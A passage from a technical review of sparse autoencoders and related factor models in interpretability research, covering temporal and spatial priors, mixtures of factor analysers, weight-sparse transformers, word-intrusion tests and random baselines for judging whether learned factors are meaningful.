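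In *Basic Method*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared a variational model with an L1 SAE on small artificial data sets with independent, correlated and anti-correlated features. In all six cases, the variational model had lower reconstruction error but more active units. With two perpendicular features of unequal variance, for example, its error was 0.010 with 12 of 32 units active, while the SAE's was 0.015 with 8 active. A code with more active units normally reconstructs better, so these results don't show an advantage at equal sparsity.

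They also proposed a Gaussian prior with a learned covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that factors could be correlated. In a linear model, this adds no new data distributions, because loadings $W$ with factor covariance $\Sigma$ give the data the same distribution as loadings $W\Sigma^{1/2}$ with uncorrelated factors. The rotation problem also remains. Any benefit has to come from the encoder, which treats the factors as independent given the data and may approximate some versions of the same model more easily than others.

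Baker and Li tested the variational approach on their one-layer language model and found no improvement. The public software for these models fixes each factor's variance at 1 by default and does no sampling. With these settings, the penalty for distance from a standard Gaussian prior reduces to half the sum of the squared factor means, so the model is a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. In their tests, adding this penalty to a TopK SAE reduced the variance explained from 90.0% to 84.6%.

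The L2 penalty also reduced the share of SAE factors that were active at less than a tenth of the average rate, from about three quarters to almost none. This is a natural effect of squaring. A contribution of size $c$ incurs a penalty of $c^2$ if one factor carries it, but only $2(c/2)^2=c^2/2$ if two factors with the same atom share it equally. Duplicating a feature therefore lowers the L2 penalty but leaves an L1 penalty unchanged.

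When Baker and Li let the model learn the variances and sample from them, the explained variance fell to 33%. Removing the penalty raised it by only about two percentage points, so most of the loss came from the sampling. TopK selects between factors with extremely close values. In a trained SAE without noise, the 256th and 257th largest values typically differed by 0.0001, while the smallest noise the software allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05. In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected sets of factors with an overlap of 0.11, where chance gives 0.07 and identical sets give 1. Even with the smallest noise, the explained variance reached only 75%.

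These experiments provide little evidence about sparse priors, because the prior was Gaussian and the sparsity came from TopK. Baker and Li mention a spike-and-slab prior as a possible next step. Using one would be closer to the model that performed best for Mohamed and colleagues.

They also trained the L2 version with two independently written programs, which at first gave clearly different results. After they matched five details of the code, such as the initial length of the atoms, the results no longer differed measurably. Two of these details, the initial distribution of the atoms and the treatment of their gradients, together changed the explained variance from 84.6% to 82.8%. A difference of this size between two priors may therefore come from the code rather than the priors.

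### Priors that link tokens

Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis to relax the assumption that the codes of different tokens are independent. It splits the code at token $t$ into a predictable part $p_t$ and a novel part $n_t$ that use the same dictionary:

$$x_t\approx W(p_t+n_t).$$

An attention layer computes $p_t$ as a weighted combination of codes from earlier tokens. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step then encodes what remains as $n_t$. Only $n_t$ has to be sparse, and only $n_t$ is independent across tokens under the new prior. The encoder can also see earlier tokens and the total code is no longer sparse, so a comparison with a standard SAE changes more than the prior.

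Trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as accurately as BatchTopK. Both had normalised errors between 0.139 and 0.152 on stories, web text and code. The predictable part made up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, because much of it stays nearly constant. The novel part explained about 65%.

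The benefits appeared in how similar the codes were to one another. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event, whereas standard SAE codes showed little similarity whether or not the tokens shared an event. In chat transcripts, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's. Standard SAE codes mainly grouped tokens by word, so all occurrences of "and" ended up together.

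Some of this follows from the design. Neighbouring tokens follow nearly the same text, so any weighted combination of earlier tokens will tend to give them similar codes. Tokens in the same event are usually close together, so a simple moving average of the activations would probably also do well on the event test.

The same caution applies to a test with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the predictable codes of the subject and the verb was about the same in both versions, while the similarity between their SAE codes varied a lot. They interpret this as evidence that the predictable code represents the correct reading. But a code that changes slowly would also show little difference between the versions.

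Lubana and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by intervening on a model. They gave it a list of words produced by a random walk on a small graph, in which each word could follow only its neighbours. After enough words, the model's predictions followed the graph. They then used the main directions of variation in the predictable codes to replace the last word's representation with that of another word. The model's predictions changed to the new word's neighbours for only four of the nine words. No other type of code produced such a change, so the predictable code contains some information that the model uses.

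These tests concern the geometry of whole codes and don't show that single coordinates of the predictable part have a meaning. The results also depend on the layer and the training. In Llama models, the novel part often took over suddenly when it used TopK, leaving the predictable part useless. Switching to BatchTopK prevented this. In a layer about 80% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part explained most of the signal. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the assumptions of standard SAEs may suit late layers but not earlier ones.

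### Priors that link image patches

Spatial-SAE, from Mencattini and colleagues, applies a similar idea to images. It writes the code of patch $i$ as $s_i+r_i$, where the smooth part $s_i$ should agree with neighbouring patches and the local part $r_i$ captures edges and small objects. Besides the L1 penalties, the loss contains a term for the smooth part,

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2,$$

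and a corresponding term that favours contrast between the local parts of neighbours.

This term resolves the ambiguity in the earlier example, where an object covers four patches and two nearly identical atoms fit equally well. If the patches form a square and the code alternates between the atoms, each of the four neighbouring pairs has a squared difference of $\lVert(1,0)-(0,1)\rVert^2=2$, and the penalty is $4\eta$. The penalty is zero if all four patches use the same atom.

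Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on artificial 16-by-16 grids of patches with known features. They drew the data from a separate generator with smooth regions and local spots, rather than from their own prior, which would have favoured their method. They varied the smoothness and local structure over 300 settings and paired each Spatial-SAE with a standard SAE trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage of settings in which Spatial-SAE scored better.

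| Sparsity rule | Match with true directions (MCC) | Detection of active features (F1) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over the four rules, recovery of the true directions was better in 288 of the 300 settings. With three of the rules, the better dictionary always had the higher reconstruction error, so choosing SAEs by that error would again have selected the wrong one.

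Spatial-SAE's encoder is also more powerful than a standard SAE's, because it uses neighbouring patches and handles the two parts of the code separately. To isolate the effect of the prior, Mencattini and colleagues trained the same two-part model without the spatial terms ($\eta=0$). Adding these terms raised F1 in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points. This is one of the cleanest tests of a prior in an SAE, because the data, architecture and sparsity rule stay the same.

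They tested real activations from the image model DINOv2, using photographs in which people had labelled every region, for example as grass or ceiling. For each label, they found the factor that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a supervised linear classifier. With TopK, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A score for whether codes are more similar within a labelled region than across its border rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures and a language model's ratings of the factors improved for all four sparsity rules.

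Standard SAEs reconstructed both slow and fast spatial patterns better, explaining 0.11 more of the variance in patterns that vary slowly across the image and 0.37 more in patterns that change from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because they locate concepts mainly in the slow patterns. This suits labels such as grass and ceiling, which cover connected regions, as the prior assumes. Someone looking for small objects or fine texture might prefer the standard SAE.

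### Dense factors inside local regions

The experiments so far keep the idea that an activation is a sparse sum of directions that have the same meaning everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop it. They use a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into $K$ regions and fits an ordinary factor analysis in each. An activation in region $k$ has the form

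$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon,\qquad z\sim N(0,I),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region and $z$ contains ten dense Gaussian factors. Given an activation, Bayes' rule yields the probability that it belongs to each region.

The model is still sparse in one respect. With 8,000 regions, the centres and loadings form a dictionary of 88,000 vectors, but an activation that clearly belongs to one region uses only 11 of them, the region's centre and its ten loadings. These 11 are always used together, whereas an SAE can combine any of its atoms. Because the factors within a region are Gaussian, the rotation problem applies to their axes, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the ten-dimensional subspace as a whole.

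The mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and were trained on 100 million activations each, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose factors separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered broad themes such as film genres. Larger concepts often spanned several regions. For 61% of 670 regions, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme.

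To compare readability, Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and calculated what share of the reconstruction, measured by the lengths of its parts, came from parts that made sense in context. The share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for public SAEs, but the size of this gap is hard to interpret because the criteria differed between the methods. Each of an SAE's many active factors needed a published description that fitted the context. A mixture has only two parts to judge, the region and the position within it, and annotators accepted the position if the activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant points lacked.

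The localisation test is more objective. It measures whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, such as the continent of a city. Researchers select components, intervene on them and check whether the model's answers change as they should. "Pointer" in the table refers to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The last two columns show supervised methods. One learns a mask, and the other, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the relevant directions directly.

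| Model | Information | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pointer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
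| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pointer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs in all eight rows, by 4 to 15 points. Even PCA, which has a single set of dense Gaussian factors, beat the SAEs in four of them. The comparison changed more than the prior, since Shafran and colleagues trained the mixtures on the benchmark's own training examples and took the SAE scores from published results.

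In a further test on Gemma, using only the centres of the regions left accuracy almost unchanged for continent, language and country, but reduced it from 80% to 39% for the pointer. Geographical facts therefore correspond mostly to regions, while the position of an answer depends on variation within them.

In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues tried to make the models write about a concept by changing their activations. A language model rated the texts for fluency and for how well they matched the concept. Moving activations towards the centre of a region gave a median score roughly twice that of SAE factors on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in an early Llama layer. Asking for the concept in the prompt and using ReFT-r1, a supervised method, both worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. The SAE method adds a direction to the activation, while the mixture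 method pulls the activation towards a point. Some of the mixture method's gain may come from this difference, because the pull cannot overshoot the region.

These results weaken the case that sparse sums of global directions are the only way to get useful components. They don't count against sparsity in general, because choosing one region among thousands is itself very sparse.

### Sparsity in the network's own weights

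Statisticians often make the loadings sparse instead of the factors. Similarly, researchers can make a neural network's weights sparse during training instead of decomposing its activations afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. The researchers also made the activations sparse, keeping only a quarter of them at each location.

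The experiment measured interpretability by the size of circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections that can perform a task alone. The 20 tasks were simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as many units as it could while keeping the error below a target, freezing each removed unit at its average activation. When sparse and dense models performed equally well on ordinary code, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size. Removing only a circuit's units from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

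The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. Another circuit determines how to close nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that very long lists would dilute the average and cause errors, and this was true of both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability. Successful predictions on new inputs are better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone. But the researchers examined three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day.

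Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero produced smaller circuits but less capable models. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

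Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse models to imitate a dense model layer by layer, using learned maps between their activations. When they changed a quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, the probability of a single quotation mark rose sharply. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. They describe these results as preliminary.

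*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. This can happen because the algorithm searches for any small set of units that performs the task, which need not be the set the full model uses. Gao and colleagues had themselves cautioned that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

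In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights, rather than circuits, across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to recognise such places. They then restored the weight only where the program detected such a place. They counted a weight as interpretable if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance on new text, and restoring it only in the other places recovered at most 25%.

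By the strictest measure, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a short description that worked on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. Drori's sparse and dense models allow a closer comparison because they share an architecture. In these, 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The difference remained among weights with similar effects on performance, so the greater importance of each remaining weight in the sparse model does not explain it. Still, about nine in ten non-zero weights in Drori's sparse model failed the test.

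Researchers have also looked for sparse computation in ordinary models, which would make the expensive training unnecessary. An article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread rewrote a transformer's computation as weights in a different basis, but this took more helpful weights than the original transformer had parameters. More encouragingly, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that no new basis is needed to match the sparsity of SAE factors. The neurons in the MLP layers of ordinary language models, which sit between the attention layers, are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits. If this holds widely, SAEs need some other advantage over neurons, such as being easier to interpret, to justify their use in circuit tracing.

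## Whether people can say what a sparse factor means

If circuits traced with neurons are as sparse as those traced with SAE factors, it matters whether the factors are easier to interpret than neurons. Whether people can interpret a factor is easiest to check in genetics, because laboratory work has produced catalogues of pathways, which are sets of genes that act together in a known process. Language models have no such catalogue, so researchers ask people or other language models to work out what a factor means, and then test the answer.

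### Gene factors and known pathways

*Molecular characterization of breast and lung tumors* applies sparse factor analysis to several kinds of measurement from the same tumours. It gives activation of the ERBB2 pathway as an example of a factor that is easy to name. ERBB2 is the gene for HER2, a growth receptor that some breast tumours overproduce and doctors routinely test for, so researchers can easily recognise a factor dominated by this gene. According to the paper, many other factors are still very hard to interpret biologically.

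For the harder cases, the paper uses gene-set enrichment analysis, which ranks all genes by their contribution to a factor and checks whether the genes of a known pathway cluster near the top. Sparse loadings don't give a full ranking, because all the genes with a loading of zero tie for last place. The analysis therefore begins by regressing each factor on the expression of the genes to get a full ranking, so it names the factor without using the zeros that help people see which genes drive it.

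A geneticist could also count how many of a factor's genes belong to a pathway. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 genes load on a factor, and that 5 of the 20 belong to a pathway of 100 genes. A random set of 20 genes would contain 5 or more from that pathway about once in 800,000 tries, so the match is convincing. An overlap of only 2 genes would not be convincing, because 2 or more overlap by chance 1.7% of the time, and a comparison with 5,000 pathways of this size would produce more than 80 such matches.

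Even the convincing match is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because a factor's genes are not a random set. The model groups genes that vary together, and such genes often share a function whether or not the factor corresponds to a single process. A factor that mixed two processes, like those in the rotated toy model, could overlap strongly with the pathways for both.

Genes can also vary together for reasons unrelated to a pathway. Tumours often gain or lose stretches of chromosome, which changes the activity of many genes there at once. *Latent Factor Analysis to Discover Pathway-Associated Putative Segmental Aneuploidies in Human Cancers* uses sparse factors to look for such changes and connect them with pathways. Tumours that overproduce ERBB2 usually do so because they carry extra copies of its region of chromosome 17, which also contains genes with other functions. The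 same factor could therefore be described as "ERBB2 pathway" or "extra copies of part of chromosome 17", even though these are different things.

Experiments can help separate such explanations. The data in the aneuploidy paper include breast cells that researchers had exposed for 24 hours to lactate, acidity or both. If a factor represents the response to acidity, it should rise in the cells exposed to acidity. This is a stricter test than checking whether two lists of genes overlap.

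A factor that matches no known pathway is also hard to interpret. The eighth factor that Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya found in breast tumours could be an unknown process or a reproducible artefact, and comparing it with a catalogue of known pathways cannot show which.

### The word intrusion test

A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents how a word is used. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, but the individual coordinates of standard word vectors usually mean nothing to a reader. To check whether a coordinate has a meaning, researchers borrowed the word intrusion test from work on topic models.

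The experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on one coordinate and adds an intruder, which has a low value on that coordinate but a high value on another. A judge sees the five words in random order and has to pick the intruder. In one question, the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", and the intruder was "identity". A judge who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time.

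This question comes from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015), which used sparse coding with an L1 penalty to convert four sets of dense word vectors into sparse ones. The sparse vectors had 10 or 20 times as many coordinates as the originals, and more than 90% of their entries were zero. Three judges each answered 100 questions about the original vectors and 100 about the sparse ones.

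The judges' average accuracy rose from 57% on the original vectors to 71% on the sparse vectors. The paper's text calls these figures agreement between the judges, but its results table lists them as accuracy and shows agreement rising from 70% to 77%. If judges guessed whenever they didn't see the pattern, they saw it in about 46% of the questions on the original vectors and 64% of those on the sparse vectors.

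The questions covered only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each set of vectors. For vectors expanded from 300 to 3,000 coordinates, that is one in 12 of the original coordinates but only one in 120 of the sparse ones. The result may therefore not hold for sparse coordinates with lower variance.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) sampled coordinates at random instead. SPINE is an early sparse autoencoder for word vectors, with 1,000 factors whose values lie between 0 and 1. Its loss penalises factors whose average value exceeds a target of 0.15, and adds a second penalty of $z(1-z)$ for each value $z$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Two values of 0.5 have the same L1 norm as a 1 and a 0, but their second penalty totals 0.5 rather than zero. This penalty corresponds to a prior with peaks at 0 and 1, which favours factors that are nearly on or off.

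Crowd workers answered questions about 300 coordinates for each type of vector, with three workers per question. The table shows how often the majority answer was right. The middle column shows results for Faruqui and colleagues' method, also with 1,000 coordinates.

| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

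The original coordinates scored barely above chance. Faruqui and colleagues' method scored higher, but still far below the 71% it reached in their own test. Random sampling probably explains part of the drop, though the judges and the number of coordinates also differed.

All three workers gave the same answer to nearly half of the questions about the SPINE vectors, compared with about a fifth for the original vectors. Three people guessing at random would agree 4% of the time.

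Part of SPINE's advantage may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgement, subject to a limit on reconstruction error. For the rival method, they kept the settings that Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on a word similarity task. The choice of penalty also seems to matter, because Subramanian and colleagues' own autoencoder, when trained with an L1 penalty, reached similar coherence only with a much higher reconstruction error.

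With 2,000 or more factors, coherence and interpretability rose, but performance on language tasks fell severely. Subramanian and colleagues point out that in the extreme case every word would have its own coordinate, which would be perfectly interpretable but much less useful. The intrusion test would not work on such vectors, since only one word would have a non-zero value on each coordinate.

### Better axes without more dimensions

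Sparse overcomplete vectors have different axes from the original vectors, and more of them. Methods that only rotate the axes show how much changing them can achieve without adding more.

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, treated a table of word vectors as a loading matrix and applied the rotations that psychologists use in factor analysis. With $\lambda_{ij}$ as the value of word $i$ on axis $j$, these rotations minimise a mixture of two sums, of which the first is

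$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ne l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2.$$

The first sum is small when each word has large values on only a few axes. For example, a word at $(1,1)$ adds 2 to the sum, but it adds nothing after a 45-degree rotation moves it to $(1.41,0)$. The second sum is small when each axis has large values for only a few words. Varimax is one member of this family.

Park and colleagues had 300 axes and many methods to compare, so they replaced the human judges with a ratio of distances. They divided the average distance between the intruder and the top five words by the average distance among those five. A ratio near 1 means the intruder does not stand out.

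For word2vec vectors, the ratio was 1.26 on the original axes, 1.48 after varimax and 1.60 after parsimax, the best rotation. Rotation changes which words rank highest on each axis but not the distances between words, so the whole improvement came from the choice of axes.

The sparse overcomplete vectors scored 1.09, lower than the original vectors, although human judges had preferred them to the originals in both earlier studies. The ratio may understate how interpretable sparse vectors are if Park and colleagues measured distances within each method's own vectors. Suppose each top word has ten active coordinates of equal strength and shares only the tested one with the other top words. The cosine distance between two top words is then 0.9, and an intruder that shares no coordinates with them is at distance 1, so the ratio is 1.11 even if any reader could spot the intruder. The ratio is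 more reliable for comparing rotations of the same vectors.

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) made such a comparison on 300-dimensional word vectors, rescaled so that all directions had variance 1, which leaves only a rotation to choose. The ratio was 1.13 for PCA's axes, 1.26 for varimax's and 1.57 for ICA's. ICA looks for axes on which the values are as far from Gaussian as possible. It does not penalize non-zero values, yet many words had large values on only a few axes. "Ferrari", for instance, was high on an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things.

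The ICA axes were also partly the same across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on vectors for seven languages and used translations only afterwards, to match the axes. English and the other languages had corresponding axes for themes such as first names, ships and the sea, and plants. In a harder test, they used the matched axes to find the translation of an English word among 50,000 candidates in each of five languages. ICA ranked the right word first 19% of the time, compared with 0.9% for PCA and 85% for a map trained on known translations. ICA evidently finds something that independently trained vectors share, but it is far from a complete common set of meanings.

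Human judges confirm the advantage of ICA over the original axes. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) tested both ends of 512 axes. Three annotators found the intruder word in 42% of cases for ICA and 31% for the original word2vec axes.

These scores look low because most ICA axes seem to have a meaning at only one end. If every axis had only one readable end, judges would be right on half of the questions and guess on the rest, and would score 60%. If readable axes have only one readable end, a score of 42% means that a little over half of the ICA axes were readable, and 31% means that about a quarter of the original axes were. Park and colleagues also found that, after rotation, axes that were coherent at one end tended to be incoherent at the other. This may be one reason non-negative codes are easier to read, since the reader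 has to interpret only one end of each factor.

In these human tests, choosing better axes added 11 percentage points without any extra dimensions. When Subramanian and colleagues tested a random sample, Faruqui and colleagues' extra sparse coordinates added 5 points for GloVe and 16 for word2vec. Much of the gain credited to sparse overcomplete codes may therefore come from better axes. SPINE's much larger gain needs another explanation, since it had the same number of coordinates as the method it beat. The most likely explanations are its nearly binary values and its tuning for coherence. This comparison is rough because none of these studies tested ICA and SPINE with the same judges.

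ICA cannot find all the features under superposition, but it is a better baseline for readability than the original coordinates, because almost any sensible choice of axes can beat those.

### Explanations from language models

The intrusion test works well for single words. But a language model's activations depend on the surrounding text, and an SAE may have tens of thousands of factors, so researchers have largely automated the work of interpreting them. In a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 factors at random from each SAE, excluding those that were almost never active. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated each factor most strongly, and it wrote a short description of the factor, such as "sentiment terms".

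A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 new texts. Fifty activated the factor at various strengths, and fifty were random texts that did not. The model predicted which texts activated the factor. The score is the share of predictions it got right, and guessing would score 0.5.

Language models are fairly good stand-ins for human judges, though not exact ones. Musil and Mareček also gave their intrusion questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models ranked ICA above the original axes, as people did, but GPT-4 found the intruder in 51% of the ICA questions, while people found it in 42%. GPT-3.5 also tended to pick words at certain positions in the list, so the researchers had to repeat every question with the words in five different orders.

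The early case for SAEs relied partly on striking examples. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers, and by the end of 2024 they had trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of encoders showed that interpretability scores from that period varied a good deal with the method.

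SAEs have since become larger and more numerous, but researchers have not always measured how readable their factors are. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they trained SAEs at three locations in each of the 28 layers. Each SAE had up to about 65,000 factors, which gives roughly 5.5 million in total at the larger SAE size. They measured how well the SAEs reconstructed activations and preserved the model's predictions, but not how many factors a person or a model could explain. They list automated labelling as future work.

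They did examine one factor closely in each of two models. They found each factor by checking which ones were active while the model refused a harmful request, then added its atom to the activations to see whether the model would refuse everything. On one set of prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model's refusals of unsafe requests rose from 69% to 95%, and its refusals of safe requests rose from 3% to 52%. The label "refusal" correctly predicted the direction of the change, but the model still answered about half of the safe requests.

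Adding a randomly chosen factor reduced refusals of unsafe requests to 2%. Adding an arbitrary factor evidently disrupts the model, so the experiment by He and colleagues is a less clean test of the label than one with a harmless control. The experiment also produced only one successful label per model, found by a targeted search, so it gives no evidence about what share of the millions of other factors have a meaning.

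### What random baselines score

A high explanation score is impressive only if a meaningless factor would score low. To find out, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts kept random values. An SAE has a decoder, whose columns are the atoms, and an encoder, whose weights determine when each factor is active. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, while the encoder learns.
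- The soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main tests used SAEs with 73,728 factors and activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The explanation score was 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active factors.

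| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one factor | Probing with five factors | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the factors whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on them. Causal editing tries to change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, researchers copy some factor values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

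Korznikov and colleagues summarise the comparison as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. They conclude that these tests cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and stress that they are criticising the tests, not SAEs.

In the three pairs, the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder was far behind in causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder was 13 points behind in probing with five factors. The frozen decoder in the table is also not purely random, because its atoms have the same covariance as real activations. When its directions were drawn uniformly instead, its one-factor probing score was 0.67.

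The tests also depend on different parts of the SAE. The explanation score depends only on which texts activate a factor, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE had a fully trained encoder, so its high score does not show that random factors are readable. The frozen-encoder baseline, which does make the activation pattern random, did much worse. Only about 30% of its factors scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Explanation scores can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, at least on average.

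Still, 30% is a lot for random directions, so one cannot infer from a factor's readability alone that training produced it. Similarly, Bolukbasi and others found in 2021 that the strongest examples for random directions often look coherent. The soft-frozen result shows that a factor can have a good description of when it is active even though its atom still points largely in a random direction. The description may therefore be a poor guide to what adding that atom to an activation would do.

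The soft-frozen atoms are less random than they sound. If $r$ is an atom's starting direction and $f$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the atom can become

$$0.8\,r+0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with $f$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to $r$, and two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of a given feature. This rules out a perfect match but leaves room for a good deal of learning.

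Their further tests fit this reading. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. With fixed, uniformly random atoms, it was 0.56. Most of the drop came between the 0.95 limit and the fixed atoms, which suggests that small learned changes to the atoms account for much of the gain over fixed random ones.

An edit that does nothing still gets an editing score of 0.5, because the score averages whether the target fact changed (0 in this case) and whether the other facts stayed the same (1). The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to doing nothing. In a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. A tie between SAEs is uninformative when none of them can edit the facts, although Korznikov and colleagues count such near-ties as evidence that the baselines are competitive.

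Random guessing also scores 0.5 in probing. With five factors, the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the soft-frozen one 0.72, which are 35 and 22 points above guessing. The raw scores therefore understate the relative difference between them.

In all 30 comparisons with repeated training runs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random ones. They were significantly better at one-factor probing in 21 of the 30 and at causal editing in 20. With only three runs per SAE, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. Variance explained separates trained from random SAEs most consistently, but simulations have shown that an SAE can score well on it with the wrong features.

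Korznikov and colleagues consider the defence that an SAE's features might be spread over groups of factors instead of sitting in single ones. They reply that even when probing with five factors, the best baseline scored only 3% to 8% lower than the trained SAE, and that people who label and steer single factors need each one to be meaningful. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to use one factor at a time, but a weaker one to the claim that training helps, because the trained SAEs scored higher with five factors in every model and layer they tested.

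### Readable factors in an untrained network

The random baselines change the SAE and keep the trained language model. A 2025 study by Heap and others, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, did the reverse. It trained ordinary SAEs on transformers whose weights were still random and found that SAEs could be used to interpret these networks too, although the networks had learned nothing.

The linear factor model helps to explain how this can happen. A transformer begins by assigning each token a vector. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but the same token always gets the same one. If $w_j$ is the vector for token $j$, the activation at the start of the network is simply

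$$x=w_j,$$

which is a sparse code with exactly one active factor. An SAE with enough factors could recover one factor per token, and a reader would correctly describe one of them as "active on the word lion". That factor is sparse, unique and readable, and it reconstructs the activation perfectly. It reflects the text and the list of tokens rather than anything the network has learned.

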